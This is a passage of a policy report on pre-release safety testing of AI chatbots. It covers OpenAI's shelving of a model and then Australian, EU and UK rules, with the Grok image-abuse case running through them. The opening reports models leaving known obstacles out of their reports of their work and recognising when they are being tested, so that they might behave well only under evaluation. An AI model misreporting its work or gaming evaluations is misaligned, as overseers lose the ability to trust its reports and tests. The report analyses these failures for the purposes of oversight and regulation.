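On 22 September, six days before the shelving became public, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. This was good practice because later models could then be given the same tests as their predecessor. By 7 October, the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed a test called "Blocker Deception", which was not among the deception tests in the original GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists it too. The name suggests that it tests whether a model reports that something prevented it from finishing a task.

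GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work, according to the card's highlights, reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This sounds close to one of the two faults reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or GPT-6.1's tendency to exceed its instructions may have mattered more. Outsiders would need the GPT-6.1 results to tell.

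OpenAI reported one specific correction, which was to adjust where the new models refuse high-risk requests after it found they had become less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards). The company also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That seems too strong as a general rule, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass pre-release checks and then behave badly with users.

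### Whether a private gate can be trusted

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that internal testing can stop a release. The company expected the model to be a major improvement, but gave up the planned launch because of test results, before the public had used it. In April 2025, it had gone ahead with a release despite its experts' doubts. A company that treated its tests as a formality would have had good reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning in the system card.

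Outsiders know of one model that OpenAI held back, but not how many others it released even though they came close to the threshold. They also can't check whether the threshold was the same in November as in September. If OpenAI lowered it next year under pressure from a competitor, the public might see the new release without learning that the threshold had changed.

Publishing the results for shelved models would help, but a company that expects embarrassing headlines whenever it stops a launch may stop fewer of them. A regulator or outside tester could instead see the threshold and the results in confidence. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments. On the day it confirmed the shelving, the company also argued in *Towards safety cases for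 frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models. It said it was still working towards full safety cases.

Anyone reviewing a pre-release check also has to ask which faults it covers. The chapters on safety, health and alignment in the GPT-6 Astra card have no heading for flattery, sixteen months after OpenAI promised to test for it before release. The company may measure it under another heading, such as mental health, but a reader could not tell from the table of contents whether a model that encouraged a man's obsession with his former partner would fail.

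## Australia: safety by design as guidance and as enforceable rules

OpenAI decided for itself which faults to test for and how bad a result had to be to stop a launch. In Australia, the online safety regulator, eSafety, has begun to make some of these choices for companies. Its work on safety by design began as advice. Parts of it are now law, but these deal mostly with child sexual exploitation, terrorism and what children can see.

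### The advice

eSafety's *Generative AI* bases safety by design on three principles: service provider responsibility, user empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. User empowerment does little for a stalking victim who doesn't use the chatbot.

In August 2023 eSafety published a position statement that applied these principles to generative AI. According to eSafety's *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, the statement contained measures companies could adopt immediately. That month, eSafety had received its first reports of students generating sexually explicit content. FST Media's *eSafety Commissioner issues recommendations to limit harms of generative AI* quotes commissioner Julie Inman Grant's warning that regulating only after the fact could become "a huge game of whack-a-troll".

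eSafety wants safety measures at every stage of a product's life. It describes the stages most concretely in a later document, eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026:

- When collecting training data, a company should keep unlawful material out. Even a model trained only on adult pornography and innocent pictures of children may be able to produce abuse material.
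- Before training a model further on users' conversations, it should check them for harmful content.
- During development, it should red-team regularly, not just before a release, and correct the model after each round.
- Once the product is in use, it should check both requests and answers, and notice when a conversation takes a harmful turn.

All of these could also help against stalking.

### The rules in force

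A company could ignore the position statement without breaking the law. The binding rules come from the Online Safety Act 2021, which provides for industry codes and standards. The Act also provides for the Basic Online Safety Expectations, which the government amended in May 2024 to deal with generative AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025). The Expectations are not binding in themselves, but companies must answer eSafety's questions about how they meet them.

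The strictest rule on assessment before release is in eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). The standard covers a wide range of websites and apps, including many chatbots. It took effect on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021* (2024), and the Federal Register of Legislation still listed it as in force in late 2026.

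Under the standard, a company may not start offering a service to Australians unless it has assessed, within the previous six months, the risk that people will use the service to generate, find or share certain illegal or extreme material. The company must write down its method, use people with relevant expertise, consider how the service is likely to change, and record the reasons for its conclusions. eSafety can demand these documents. The company must also take account of relevant published safety-by-design guidance, so eSafety's advice now has some legal weight.

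Some of the riskiest chatbots are exempt from the pre-launch assessment. The exemption covers "high impact" generative AI, meaning services that can produce pornography or material that Australia's classification scheme would ban, unless their controls make that risk immaterial. These services automatically have a fixed set of duties, which is presumably why eSafety didn't ask them to assess their own level of risk first. A company whose controls take its service out of this category may have to complete the assessment, unless another exemption applies, such as the one for services sold to businesses.

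High-impact services lose this exemption when they change. Before a material change that would increase the risk, the company must assess the changed service. It must also work out which features and settings would best reduce the risk, and build them in. It has to notify eSafety of new features unless it reasonably believes they won't significantly increase the risk of generating high-impact material.

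A newer set of rules is meant to keep age-restricted material away from children. Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* reports nine codes, most of which took effect on 9 March 2026. The most relevant to chatbots, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), explicitly includes companion chatbots that can produce the restricted material. Companion chatbots are built to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) requires a similar assessment from social networks with a companion chatbot feature.

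Under the Schedule 6 code, a company estimates the risk that Australian children will generate each of five kinds of material: pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, severe violence and instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages where feasible. If it is moderate, the company can either check ages or prevent the material, with regular tests of its models. The company must record its method and reasons. A high-risk service must also consider protective features before any change that is likely to significantly increase the risk to children.

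| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Main harms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Online Safety Expectations | In force, but not binding | Online harms generally | Companies must answer eSafety's questions |
| 2024 standard | In force | Child exploitation, terrorism, serious crime and violence, drugs | Before launch, with exemptions, and before a change that increases the risk |
| Age-restricted material codes | In force | Children's access to sexual, violent and self-harm material | A risk rating, and a review of features before some changes |
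| Digital duty of care | Passed by Parliament on 25 November 2026 | Seriously harmful material and conduct | Every year, in writing |

For a breach of the codes or standards, eSafety can ask the Federal Court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

### Questions for four companion chatbot companies

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. It asked how they had protected children between July and September that year, particularly from sexual exploitation, pornography and self-harm material. Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, put the maximum penalty for failing to respond at A$49.5 million, while Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety* put it at A$825,000 a day.

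The companies' answers differed widely.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | None |
| Red-teaming | All models in use | All models in use, and before each release | Some models | Some models |
| Checks on answers | All relevant models | All models it hosted itself | Some models | None |
| Later changes | Age checks, and no chat for Australians under 18 | No free access in Australia | A standing instruction against child exploitation and encouragement of self-harm | Withdrew from Australia |

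None of the four had robust age checks. Chub AI had blocked explicit characters for Australians since July 2025, but users who searched for some of them saw a message suggesting a VPN, which would hide their location. It then blocked the whole country from 1 October, two weeks before the formal notice. eSafety links this withdrawal to its contact with the company.

Nomi said it had held back models that failed red-teaming for self-harm, which amounts to a release gate. This is notable for a company with seven employees, although Nomi did not test every model. Chub AI also red-teamed but made no changes in response during the three months. Both companies would have given the same answer to a regulator that asked only whether they red-team.

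eSafety also asked for the error rate of each safety tool. Chub AI had none. Nomi said it no longer recorded the rates for some tools and did not know them for others. Chai described its error rates as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said its methods did not produce such figures, though it measured its filters in other ways. So the notices revealed which safeguards the companies had, but hardly anything about how well they worked. eSafety did not test the chatbots itself to verify the answers.

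The regulator announced no penalties with the report, and said that choosing these four companies did not in itself indicate concern about their compliance. The inquiry still seems to have had some effect, though the new codes may have been as important. Character.AI introduced age checks in early 2026, and Chai had ended free access in Australia by 8 March, the day before the codes took effect.

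### The companies' objections

Some of the companies objected to what eSafety expected of them. eSafety had asked the companies whether they used sentiment analysis, which estimates from a user's words whether the person is upset, so that the chatbot can change its responses or suggest help. None did. Chai called it a "technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said it looked for harmful intent instead. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress without a separate tool.

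eSafety's answer in the report is that suitably trained models can interpret context and coded language, and can notice when a conversation is moving towards self-harm. Chai's point is still a reasonable one for stalking, because a man planning to follow someone may be perfectly cheerful. A tool that looks for his intent has a better chance of noticing than one that looks for his mood.

Small companies often build on models they did not make, so they may not know what the training data contained. Only about 17 per cent of Nomi's models were its own, and Chub AI had none. The 2024 standard lets a company that cannot see or control part of a model rely on other measures. But eSafety insists that the company can still filter requests and answers, and remains responsible for doing so. It also accepts that a small company may lack the money or staff to red-team every model, but warns that this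 leaves users more exposed. This seems right, since a company's small size does not make its chatbot any safer for users.

### The digital duty of care

Existing rules address harm largely by regulating categories of material. An independent review found that the law had not kept pace with changes online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The government published a draft of a broader law on 8 September 2026, and Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November.

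The duties in Australia's Digital Duty of Care law cover chatbot providers as well as social media, games and apps, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. Telecompaper's earlier report, *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*, gave the bill's maximum penalty as A$109.2 million. When the law passed, ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) described possible fines of several billion dollars.

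Smalley (2026) writes in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the law will require companies to write a risk assessment every year and to identify major design changes that create new harms. An annual assessment does not have to come before a release. A company could launch a chatbot in February and assess it in December, when people might have used it for ten months, and still meet a yearly deadline. The requirement on design changes comes closer to safety by design, but how close depends on whether the company has to identify the new harm before making the change.

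The draft law would have replaced the existing codes and standards as well as the Expectations, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). If the final Act does the same and nothing replaces the 2024 standard's stricter rule on launches, Australia could have a wider duty but a weaker check before release.

Mallesons, a law firm, also raised the concern that such a broad duty might discourage lawful expression. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued instead that the draft was too narrow, because its focus on harmful content and conduct would in practice leave out risks to elections, media freedom and fundamental rights.

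### Would the rules cover help with stalking?

The 2024 standard comes closest among the rules now in force. Its less severe category of material, class 1B, includes detailed instruction in crime given "without justification". Stalking is a crime in Australia, so the plan Grok wrote for following an ex-partner could plausibly qualify. But the material must also be serious enough for the classification scheme to ban it, and the standard takes account of any educational merit. A reply that contains only a private person's address gives no instruction, so it would probably fall outside the category however dangerous it was.

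Even if a stalking plan counts as class 1B material, only some of the duties cover it. The maker of a high-impact chatbot must consider class 1B material when it assesses a material change, which might include giving the chatbot live search. But the specific duties to prevent harmful answers and to test models regularly apply only to child exploitation and pro-terror material. For class 1B material, the company's main duty is reactive: it must act once it learns that a user has broken its terms. It must also provide a way to report such material, but only for account holders and users, which may exclude a woman whose former husband is using the chatbot to follow her.

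The age-restricted material codes help even less, because they cover instructions for violence only where there is a risk that children will generate them. A chatbot company can meet its main duty for a high-risk service by checking that users are adults, which would not stop an adult stalker.

eSafety's notices also concentrated on children's exposure to harm. One finding from its accompanying survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 did concern harm to others. Among those who had used an AI companion or assistant, 4 per cent said one had suggested that it was okay to do something that might upset or hurt someone else. The survey doesn't show what the chatbots suggested or whether any child acted on it.

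The digital duty of care offers adults more protection. Smalley reports that it will require protection from threats of violence and rape and from other behaviour that could cause significant harm. Stalking easily fits that description. It remains unclear whether a company breaches the duty when its chatbot privately advises a stalker and the victim never uses the service.

eSafety may not have to wait for an answer before asking about the problem. The Expectations concern the safety of Australians generally, so while they remain in force it could probably ask the maker of a general chatbot how often its model refuses to help a stalker, and how the company knows.

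## The European Union: Grok's image editing and the duty to assess a feature first

It is still unclear whether Australia's new duty of care will require companies to look for harms before they change a product. The European Union adopted a rule in 2022 that requires this of its largest online services, but only for features likely to have a serious effect. The EU is now investigating whether X broke that rule with Grok, which people used in December 2025 and January 2026 to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed.

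### How people used Grok to undress others

Grok Imagine is xAI's tool for making and editing pictures and videos. Fedorczyk, in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, describes using it to sexualise photographs of people as extremely straightforward. A user uploaded a photograph and asked Grok to remove the person's clothes. Grok then produced an image of the person in underwear, a bikini or transparent clothing, or in a sexualised pose. It could also post the result publicly on X, so a single request could create the picture and show it to a large audience.

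xAI had plenty of warning. According to Fedorczyk, who studies AI and criminal justice at Oxford, Grok's video generator produced sexual deepfakes of celebrities (realistic fakes made with AI) when it launched. Over the following months Grok made sexualised pictures of ordinary women, and victims raised concerns. Wide attention came only when users made such pictures of children, some as young as eleven, and of the Princess of Wales.

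Estimates of the scale of the abuse measure different things. At the peak in early January, users had Grok digitally undress people thousands of times an hour in its public replies on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). That figure excludes any images made privately. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that users generated and shared at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X.

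Moderators removing such pictures one at a time would have struggled to keep up. Vergnolle cites press reports of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users.

### Four responses in January

On 3 January Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The next day X warned that it would remove unlawful material, permanently suspend the accounts responsible and work with the police. Both statements addressed users, and neither changed how Grok would respond to a request to undress a colleague. Removing a picture also helps only partly, because explicit material can rarely be fully removed once it is online, as Fedorczyk points out.

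X then limited image creation through Grok to paying subscribers. Fewer people could make the pictures, and a payment record may make an offender easier to trace, but subscribers could still make them. Fedorczyk objects that X appeared to be treating sexual abuse as a premium service.

PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* quotes an announcement from later in January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction applied to all users, including subscribers, which was more or less an admission that the paywall had not solved the problem.

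As worded, this restriction was still narrow. Fedorczyk describes pictures of women tied up, gagged or covered in blood, and a rule about clothing would not obviously stop a violent picture of a fully dressed woman. An announcement also does not show how well a restriction works. To find out, a tester would have to try the original requests and reworded versions on each of X, the Grok app and Grok's website, because a company can filter one and not the others.

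Engineers who follow the ranking of safety measures used for machinery leave warnings until last. X began with warnings and restricted the pictures only after the abuse had peaked. Each step was a reactive fix that left a gap for the next one to fill, and meanwhile people kept finding altered pictures of themselves online.

### What the Digital Services Act requires before a launch

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), known as the Digital Services Act, reserves its strictest duties for very large online platforms and search engines, including X. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

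Article 34 requires such a service to identify, analyse and assess its systemic risks, roughly those that affect the public at large and not just a few customers. The risks can come from the service's design, from related systems or from how people use it, so the company must consider misuse as well as faults. For each risk, it must consider how severe and probable the harm is.

The company must assess these risks at least once a year, and before it launches any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on them. Article 35 then requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it has found.

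X could have rated sexual deepfakes as a very probable misuse of Grok's image editing before releasing it, because Fedorczyk notes that they have been spreading since at least 2016. A few hours of tests with photographs of consenting adult staff would have shown whether Grok would make them. X could then have blocked such edits, stopped Grok from publicly posting edited pictures of people, or held back the feature until one of these measures worked.

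The duty has two weaknesses. A company does not have to wait for the Commission's approval before it launches the feature, so the assessment won't hold up a release unless the company decides that it should. The company also makes the initial judgement of whether a feature is likely to have a critical impact, and if it hasn't examined the feature closely, it can easily conclude that no assessment is needed.

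### The Commission's case against X

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, two weeks after the British regulator opened its own. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers two possible failures concerning Grok. X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. X may also have failed to carry out a separate assessment before the launch and send it to the Commission.

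The Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised", but it has not yet decided whether X broke the law. Vergnolle described the investigation as still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

The strongest public evidence against X is that none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, which Vergnolle found while examining them for a forthcoming study. This does not quite prove that X never assessed Grok, since X could have sent the Commission a separate report that the public hasn't seen.

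X might also argue that Grok is a different product, made by xAI, and does not belong in an assessment of X. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and found that Grok comes in three variants. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X had to assess it in both cases. This seems right at least for the Grok that people tag in conversations on X, which replies publicly on the platform. It is less obvious for Grok's separate website, where Futurism's reporters asked for home addresses.

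X did assess the risk of child sexual abuse material in general. One of its reports called this a "highly adversarial area" but treated the risk as under control and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle attributes this partly to a narrow idea of child protection that focused on users' ages and children's access to X. A child whose photograph an adult uploads may never have had an account, just as a stalking victim may not use the chatbot.

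A ruling against X might still do little about stalking. Grok published on X what appeared to be Dave Portnoy's address, so a full assessment of Grok's deployment there should have covered home addresses too. But the Commission's announcement gives manipulated sexual images as its example and does not mention addresses or stalking. X could satisfy the Commission on images without changing how Grok handles home addresses or requests that could help a stalker.

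### What ChatGPT's designation requires

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI has four months to comply, and PPC Land (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits, publish transparency reports and give researchers access to data.

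The first assessment will come late because ChatGPT has been available since 2022. The duty to assess before release will matter more for features OpenAI adds next. If it gave ChatGPT a new way to search for people, for example, it would have to consider before launch whether the feature was likely to have a critical impact.

Article 34 does not name stalking, but several of the risks it lists cover it. One is harm to the rights to private and family life and to the protection of personal data, which a chatbot threatens when it finds a private person's address. These rights protect men as well as women. Another is gender-based violence, as the Commission's case against X shows. The Commission's short press summary on designating ChatGPT left out gender-based violence and referred to "users'" well-being, which would not include a victim who never uses ChatGPT. But OpenAI has to follow the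 law's wording, and would struggle to justify leaving stalking out of its risk assessment.

It is harder to say how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, so the Commission might likewise supervise only ChatGPT's search. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which OpenAI would then have to assess too.

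This could matter a great deal to a stalking victim. A request to find someone's current address would probably use search and so fall within the rules, but ChatGPT can assure a man that his former partner still loves him without searching for anything. Most known cases in which chatbots encouraged stalkers are more like the second example.

Designation may also help outsiders check OpenAI's work. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether a company's measures are adequate. For example, they could ask for the results of any tests OpenAI had run on requests for help with stalking. Other researchers have a right only to data already public on ChatGPT's interface, which would not include private conversations.

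### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The Digital Services Act regulates a service because many people use it, whereas the AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI itself. The AI Act also applies to developers outside the EU if they sell or offer their models in the EU, as the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have been in force since August 2025. The law firm Cooley notes that the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

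The strictest of these duties apply to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, carry out and document red-teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how a developer can meet these duties. The developer decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model against that level, and gives the AI Office a report on the model. This is much closer to a release gate than anything in Article 34, because the developer has to explain in the report why the risk is acceptable, and the report is normally due before release.

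The Code names four risks that developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Help with stalking is not one of the systemic risks the Code lists. Harmful manipulation, which is listed, covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, not a chatbot that feeds a man's obsession. A developer must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and could choose to add stalking.

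The Act's definition makes this choice unlikely. A systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and finding a classmate's timetable doesn't require those abilities. One could reply that a small failure rate across hundreds of millions of users adds up to a large harm, and that newer models are better at combining scraps of personal information. Still, a developer with a limited testing budget will probably spend it on the four risks that the AI Office is certain to ask about. xAI showed a similar preference for spectacular harms in its published refusal test, which covered twelve crimes but not stalking.

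### The ban on undressing tools

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of people without their consent. The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National governments and the European Parliament added it in 2026 in response to what Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* called global outrage over Grok.

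The rule in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) nevertheless requires safety by design as well as reactive fixes. It forbids a developer to offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also covers a general system like Grok if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the developer must correct misuse that people observe or report.

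The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. They count as adequate if they match best current practice and demonstrably prevent such pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely. A developer needs test results to demonstrate that, so in effect the rule requires evidence before release, although it sets no pass mark. The MEP Sergey Lagodinsky said the rule targets developers because "we cannot enforce human behaviour here" (Euronews, 2026).

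Red-teaming for child abuse material is legally awkward because a successful test produces material that the law forbids. The regulation allows for legitimate tests where national law provides a defence. Testing whether a model will help with stalking is legally much simpler, since the tester can invent the person to be followed.

The ban would not have caught every picture in the Grok affair. For adults, it depends on what the picture shows:

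| Picture of an identifiable adult who has not consented | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude made from a clothed photograph | Yes |
| Realistic sexual act | Yes |
| Underwear or a bikini that covers the intimate parts, with no sexual act | No |
| Cartoonish or physically impossible body | No |
| Existing nude with only the background changed | No |

Many of the reported Grok pictures put women in bikinis or underwear, so a system that made only those could remain on sale. Tech Policy Press also reports a concern from Belén Luna Sanz, a women's rights advocate, that victims may struggle to show they are identifiable. This could be difficult when the picture doesn't show the face, although a name or location can also identify someone.

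National authorities enforce the ban and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their annual turnover, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites. That is a poor start, but it is only one day's evidence, and the Commission is still consulting on draft guidelines.

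No similar ban exists for help with stalking. Lawmakers could copy the structure of this one, and xAI would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since its own policy forbids it. But lawmakers would have to define which answers are forbidden, which is much harder than defining a forbidden image. Officials can usually see whether a picture shows a naked person, but many requests could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the answers to those would be difficult to classify.

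### Proving that an assessment was missing or inadequate

If a company had to assess a feature and didn't, the Commission needs to show little more than the launch date and the absence of a report. It doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm, or that a better assessment would have prevented the harm. But it must first establish that the feature belonged to the service and was likely to have a critical impact, and X's reports show that these points can be disputed.

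When a company has assessed a risk, the Commission has to show that the assessment was inadequate, as it is now trying to do with Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements. Meta had identified the risk, but the Commission provisionally finds that it did not sufficiently assess tactics scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. The risk also remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports, which the Commission takes as a sign that Meta failed to learn from experience.

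Both arguments could apply to stalking. An assessment that never considered rejected ex-partners would have an obvious gap, much as Meta's allegedly neglected common scams. But the Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and published these preliminary findings on 3 December 2026. A chatbot developer might release several new models in that time. Meta can still contest the findings before any fine, which could reach 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

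The difference in difficulty creates a bad incentive. A company that writes a short, vague assessment and rates a risk as low may be harder to punish than one that writes nothing, although its users and their victims are no safer. The campaign groups Liberties and EPD found that the first reports under the Digital Services Act contained very little data on whether companies' measures worked. They argue that the Commission now has enough experience to set a consistent format for these reports.

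For a chatbot, such a format could require the company to report the kinds of request it tested, the number of attempts, the share the chatbot refused and any changes it made as a result. The Commission could then repeat some of the tests, which it cannot do if the report only calls a risk low. The Commission will be able to see if OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT leaves out stalking, but if the assessment mentions stalking without giving results, the Commission may have to test ChatGPT itself.

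## The United Kingdom: chatbots outside the law and proposals for tests before release

Some chatbots fall outside Britain's online safety law, so their makers don't have to assess their risks under it. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand a risk assessment of ChatGPT's search function. In December 2026 the British government began consulting on how to bring these chatbots under the law. Academics, MPs and peers have proposed stricter rules, including making it a criminal offence to release a dangerous chatbot.

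### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act 2023 for social networks, search engines and pornography sites, so it covers only chatbots that work like one of these. Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces the Act, says a chatbot isn't covered if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases to answer them, and it can't produce pornography.

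Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces. Pictures that a chatbot makes without searching the web are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other. The law firm Katten notes that once someone posts such a picture on a social network, the Act treats it like a picture made by a person.

| What the chatbot does | Do the duties on illegal content apply? |
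|---|---|
| Replies publicly on a social network | Yes |
| Answers privately after searching the web | Yes, for what it finds through the search |
| Answers privately from the model alone | No |
| Produces pornography privately, without searching | No, but the company must check users' ages |

Stalking is one of the Act's priority offences, the crimes that companies must do most to prevent. But whether the Act covers a chatbot's answer has little to do with how dangerous the answer is. As with ChatGPT's search function in the EU, the Act probably covers a request for someone's address but may not cover private encouragement of a man's obsession. Even for the address, the duties apply only if the answer is illegal, and giving a correct address is often legal.

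### What a company must assess before a change

Since March 2025, a company that runs a covered social network or search service has had to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that users will encounter illegal content. It must update the assessment before making any significant change to the service. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess the risks to them.

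This duty is broader than its European counterpart because it isn't limited to services with tens of millions of users and it applies to any significant change, even one unlikely to have a critical impact. A social network must also manage the risk that people will use it to commit priority offences such as stalking, so X should have considered that risk when it let Grok reply publicly with search results.

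As in Europe, though, the company itself judges whether the duty applies, and it needs no approval to launch. It also decides how much testing to do, so it might base an assessment on staff opinion even when an afternoon of test requests would give a better answer.

### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about Grok's sexualised pictures of real people and gave the company four days to explain. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) announced a formal investigation, partly into whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Three days later Ofcom welcomed X's new restrictions on Grok but kept the case open. A reactive fix can stop further harm without settling whether the company should have found the problem before launch.

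The gap in the Act soon kept Ofcom from investigating the creation of illegal pictures on Grok's separate website, though it could investigate the same kinds of pictures on X. In February Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography, which fall under a different part of the Act.

By October Ofcom had narrowed the case against X as well. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some age-restricted pornography on X had remained accessible to users whose age had not been verified. X corrected this when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had broken its duties to protect children, without reaching a decision. It was still investigating whether X had met its duties on illegal content. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not announced a provisional finding against X, which must come before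 any final decision. It hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

X could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases Ofcom can also ask a court to block a service, but only while the company is still breaking the law, so a company can avoid a block by correcting the fault after a scandal. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, suggests allowing orders against services that have stopped a breach but could easily resume it. Griffiths also raises the possibility of letting Ofcom order urgent changes itself during an investigation. That might have helped in January, but it would still come after the harm had begun.

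McGlynn and colleagues point out that the Grok affair happened even though the Act already covered Grok on X. This is a good reason to doubt that extending the Act to more chatbots will be enough. Lucie Audibert of AWO, a data rights agency, told them that Ofcom had greatly expanded its enforcement but lacked the resources to deal with the biggest systemic problems.

### Testing how an abuser would use ordinary features

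The Act also required Ofcom to write guidance on protecting women and girls. Ofcom published it in late 2025, and it recommends abusability testing, which means testing how an abuser could use a product's ordinary features against someone else. Red-teamers often try to get past a chatbot's safeguards, while an abusability test can find ways to abuse features that are working as designed.

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to repeat a web search every morning and send the user a summary. Most people would use this to follow a football team or look for a flat. An abusability test might go as follows:

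1. The testers list people who might misuse the feature and what those people already know. A former partner knows far more about his target than a stranger does.
2. They write down what each person would want from it. The former partner might want regular news of one private individual.
3. They try to get it, using an invented person or a colleague who has agreed to take part. They continue for at least a week, because a single summary may look harmless when a series of them would reveal someone's routine.
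4. They rate how likely and severe the harm is. They include harm to people who don't use the chatbot and would never know about the searches.
5. The designers change the feature, perhaps by limiting repeated searches to general topics and public figures.
6. The testers check what the change has broken. A woman who wants to know if someone publishes her address has a good reason to ask for alerts about a private person, namely herself, so the designers might allow these if she can show who she is.
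7. The developer keeps the whole test and repeats it when the model or the search tool changes.

People who work with victims would be most useful in the first two steps. An engineer may think of a stranger who wants an address, while a domestic abuse worker will also think of a husband who has the password to his wife's account.

Companies can ignore the guidance without breaking the law. McGlynn and colleagues, the End Violence Against Women coalition and the Revenge Porn Helpline want the government to make it mandatory, so that companies' risk assessments would have to address violence against women specifically. But the guidance is for services under the Act, so a mandatory version would still not cover chatbots outside the Act.

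### Why product-safety law leaves out a browser chatbot

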